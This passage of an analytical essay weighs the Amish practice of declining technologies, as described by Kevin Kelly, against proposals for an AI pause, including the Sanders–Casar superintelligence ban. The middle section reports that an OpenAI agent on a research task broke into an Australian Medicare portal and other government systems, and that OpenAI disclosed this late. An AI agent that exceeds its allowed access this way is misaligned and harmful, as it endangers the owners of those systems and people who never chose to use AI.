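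None of this required a whole population to share a faith or give up something it already used. Small professional communities set many of the limits, and scientists who care about their standing among colleagues are perhaps like members of a church district. Regulators could then impose limits on people who disagreed. Visibility also helped, because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret for long, but Korzekwa warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

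He has a more basic doubt about his evidence, which is that it is often unclear who would have made money from the technologies that societies held back. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for instance, is cleaner air, which no company can sell. AI companies expect to capture much more of the value they create, so the temptation to develop AI may be stronger. Even so, the cases count against Kelly's general pessimism, because they show that large, divided societies can refuse or delay a valuable technology. This evidence comes from regulators and scientists much more than from the Amish.

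Korzekwa judged in 2023 that the public seemed prepared to support concrete limits on AI development. But he did not think people yet saw building AI in defiance of regulations as villainous, as they would see building an unauthorised nuclear reactor.

People can share an opinion without having made a collective choice. Those who like the idea of limits on AI have not agreed on what should slow down, for how long, or who should make it happen. They have promised nothing, and they can go on using chatbots because everyone around them does. An Amish church asks its members a narrower question, whether they may own a particular device, and they have already promised to follow the answer. Italian opposition to nuclear power also began as opinion, and it became a decision when voters answered specific questions in the 1987 referendum and the government had the power to close the plants.

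## Whether declining to use AI is a guide to stopping its development

Amish churches practise non-adoption, declining to use technologies that already exist, whereas an AI pause is non-development, in which nobody builds the technology, at least for a time. Arguing from Amish practice to a pause assumes that what holds for using a technology also holds for building it. Italy's referendum led to the closure of Italian reactors but made no difference to those in France. That outcome can satisfy a country that only wants to keep nuclear plants off its own soil, but it would not satisfy most people who want an AI pause, because they fear what AI will do wherever somebody builds it.

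### Why one developer won't stop alone

An Amish church that refuses the car gets most of what it wanted, such as members who spend Sunday close to home, no matter how many cars its neighbours buy. A company that stops developing AI is in a worse position because a rival can continue and take its customers.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pause or build. The numbers below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result first in each pair.

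| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by building. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

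A law could change these payoffs by penalizing anyone who builds. If the penalty is worth 2 points, building alone yields 2 instead of 4, and building alongside a rival yields 0 instead of 2, so pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But the penalty has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, then A pauses, B builds, and A ends up with 1, which was its worst possible result before the law.

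Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants a mandatory pause in the United States. He said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for a law instead of voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address competition from a rival in another country.

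The promises look weak. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay work if their technology outran their ability to keep it safe, and that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Sanders is not a neutral judge of these companies, but the table gives a reason to expect such promises to fail even when the people making them are sincere.

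The table also rests on the assumption that building alone is a prize. Someone who expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to destroy everyone, including its makers, would give building alone a much lower value. If it is worth 2 instead of 4, each developer would rather pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too, and inspectors matter more than fines. President Trump evidently sees a prize. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call. Leaders who believed the warnings would reach an agreement much more easily.

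### People who never chose it

Amish churches can concentrate on their own members partly because refusing a technology usually spares them most of its harm. Cars are a partial exception, since Amish families in buggies still have to share the road with them. Kelly observes that early critics worried about the people inside cars, but people outside them turned out to face much of the danger.

AI can harm non-users from much further away. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agent found a way to make the server run its instructions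 without a private account or password, and also reached three other government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files.

OpenAI noticed the break-in during mid-August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

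A statistics portal is a fairly mild target, and the breach is poor evidence for a coming catastrophe. But neither individual Australians declining to use AI nor a national Ordnung against chatbots could have prevented it, because the agent belonged to an American company and arrived over the internet. Kelly notes that people will accept a thousand times as much risk from something voluntary as from something mandatory. If so, people who refuse AI have good reason to want a say in how others develop it, which an Ordnung doesn't give them.

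### Whether governments could bind the builders

Far fewer people can build advanced AI than can use it. A bishop who opposes smartphones has to consider everyone in his district who might carry one, while a government that wanted to pause AI could start with a few companies and the data centres where they train and run their models. This is the most promising reply to the competitive problem, because a law or treaty might reach every developer that matters.

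*To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. He chose data centres as a way to slow the technology, according to *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and that 46 of 47 measures restricting them passed in the November midterm elections.

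These votes are weaker support for a pause than they look. People may object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use and still be happy for it to be built elsewhere. A local ban may then only move the building, as Kelly expects local bans generally to do. A data centre's size makes it easier for inspectors to find, but they would still face Korzekwa's problem of telling what the computers inside are doing. Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would come much closer to binding both developers in the table than any number of county ordinances.

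### The proposed American ban

In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a direct attempt to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

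The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Unlike Amish shunning, which a church can use against members who break a promise, the law would apply to people who had made no such promise.

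It would still bind them only where American law applies. The sponsors therefore want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Those agreements would have to provide most of the deterrence that the penalty provides in the two-developer example.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticises the bill for banning systems because of what they could do rather than harm they have done. The bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do this, so the article concludes that the bill would outlaw what the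 leading companies are now developing. Casar says it would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. They could both be right, because a law might stop the most capable general models but still allow a program that reads X-rays.

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, says Sanders will try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him. That majority may not want this bill, and Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks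 it might attract some Republicans.

### Trying first

In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders conceded that the fears about AI might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Kelly describes the precautionary principle, which he rejects, in almost the same words. The principle began in a mild form at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under the summit's declaration, scientific uncertainty did not justify delaying cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Stricter later versions require proof of safety first.

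Kelly objects that every good thing does harm somewhere, so a strict version would permit nothing. It also neglects the harm of going without. His main example is DDT, an insecticide that helped cut malaria by 70 percent in the 1950s, when people sprayed it inside their homes. Farmers also spread it on cotton by the ton, and it got into rivers and wildlife. The United States banned it in 1972, other countries followed, and malaria rose again in Asia and Africa. But by Kelly's own account, DDT was a disaster on cotton and a success indoors. That supports restricting how people use a technology, as an Ordnung often does, more than it supports leaving the technology unrestricted.

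He also doubts that anyone can predict a technology's important effects. Many people imagined a horseless carriage, but it was much harder to imagine traffic jams, which appeared only once there were hundreds of thousands of cars. This is why he admires the Amish, whom he considers "far more scientific" about adopting technology than most secular professionals. They watch early adopters, check whether life improves after they remove a device, and are still discussing cars after a century.

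The Amish are an awkward precedent for a ban on building something nobody has tried. In Kelly's account, they let Ivan, a habitual early adopter, try a new gadget. The closest equivalent in AI is staged deployment, in which a company releases a model to a few users, watches what happens, and withdraws it if things go badly.

Ivan's trial works because he can give the gadget back and the church will still be there to tell him to. When credit cards led to debts, relatives helped pay them. If nobody can undo the first serious failure, the community has no chance to apply the lesson. If each trial had a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 50 of them would be 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. A community that had survived 49 might well conclude from its spotless record that the technology was safe, even though the next trial would be as dangerous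 as the first.

Kelly singles out technologies that can copy themselves, including artificial minds that make smarter artificial minds, and admits that their speed makes them harder to try out. "Once copies are released they are hard to take back," he writes, and he cites security experts who say no computer virus has ever gone extinct. Yet he calls a moratorium on such technologies "exactly the wrong thing to do", because he thinks they are inevitable and that bans would drive them underground and bring out their worst traits. He instead wants a "try-atorium", in which people take up these technologies early and train them as parents train children.

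The comparison with children assumes that there will be time to correct mistakes, which pause advocates doubt. Another of Kelly's arguments supports their case. In EconTalk's *Kelly on Technology and What Technology Wants* (2010), a podcast interview, he describes taking a page of farm tools from a century-old mail-order catalogue and finding that somebody still makes every one of them new. He infers that attempts to prohibit technology are doomed because inventions are so hard to get rid of. If he is right, people should refuse a dangerous technology before anyone invents it.

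Kevin Kelly told EconTalk that several people usually arrive at an invention independently once the technologies it needs are in place. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, and for any pause that covers only one company. It is less of a problem for a temporary pause that covers all the developers with enough computing power, since even Kelly accepts that people can postpone a technology.

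The Medicare breach shows another limit of staged deployment. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work, so the harm apparently came before a cautious company would start releasing a model to a few customers. Nobody was watching the way Ivan's neighbours watch him. OpenAI took about two months to notice, and Services Australia, the agency that received the email, then took until 22 September to ask the company for details.

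A pause advocate can still borrow two things from the Amish. The first is a default of "no", or at least "not yet", so that anyone who wants a new technology has to ask first. The second is the right to withdraw permission, even years later. Ivan agrees to this before his trial begins, when he could easily give the gadget up. A government could likewise write the grounds for withdrawal into a developer's licence before businesses came to depend on the model. The developer would also have to keep control of every copy, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Sanders and Casar bill has elements of both, since it provides for approvals before release and supervised removal of dangerous capabilities. Somebody could support these measures without wanting a general pause.

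### Living on other people's inventions

The Amish rely on many things they don't make. Kelly points out that they don't mine the metal in their mowers, refine their kerosene, manufacture their solar panels or train their own doctors. If they did, they would have to run heavy industry that they would not want near their homes. He concludes that they live inside the technium, his word for the interdependent system of the world's technology. He looked for similar communities in Asia and the Islamic world and found only scattered small groups, such as Jain monks in India who refuse to ride in cars or trains. He suggests that opting out of technology makes sense only where there is a lot of it.

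The Amish also rely on outsiders for evidence. If a technology's drawbacks are clear by the time the Amish adopt it, that is because other people have already experienced those drawbacks.

Kelly then asks what would happen if everyone did the same, which he calls the ubiquity test. If everyone lived like the Amish, he argues, people would have far fewer choices about what to become. A web designer has a career only because tens of thousands of other people developed computers and the internet. Amish children enter a few traditional occupations, so their communities don't produce doctors who might make the next medical breakthrough, which is a loss to outsiders too. Kelly's dilemma is that people may be most content with very little technology of their own, but can choose to live that way only if others have created a great deal of it.

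This argument is strong against making the whole Amish way of life a policy for everyone, but much weaker against refusing one technology. If every country gave up superintelligence, the mines, refineries and medical schools would carry on, and most invention would continue. Kelly himself does not want technologies that close off options for other people, and gives lethal weapons as an example. He also wrote approvingly in 2010 that the world's stock of nuclear weapons had fallen from 65,000 in 1986 to 20,000.

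The objection gets stronger as a ban gets broader, because people use AI to invent other things. Kelly imagines outsiders developing a cure for cancer that the Amish would accept, and a long enough pause on the AI used to speed up medical research could delay such a cure. The dispute over the bill's precursor traits therefore matters, because a ban confined to superintelligence would give up benefits that nobody has yet had, while one that covered today's leading models would also take away tools that people already use.

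A country can copy the Amish habit of learning from outsiders only if another country adopts the technology first and the harm stays there. A government could keep chatbots out of its schools for five years, watch what happened to pupils in a neighbouring country that allowed them, and then decide. That would be sensible, because any damage to the pupils' education would be confined to the neighbouring country. This approach would not work for AI that can break into a foreign server or help somebody make a biological weapon, because the waiting country could be among the victims. In a worldwide pause there would be no neighbour to watch, so governments would need other evidence, perhaps from tests on less capable systems, to decide when to end it.
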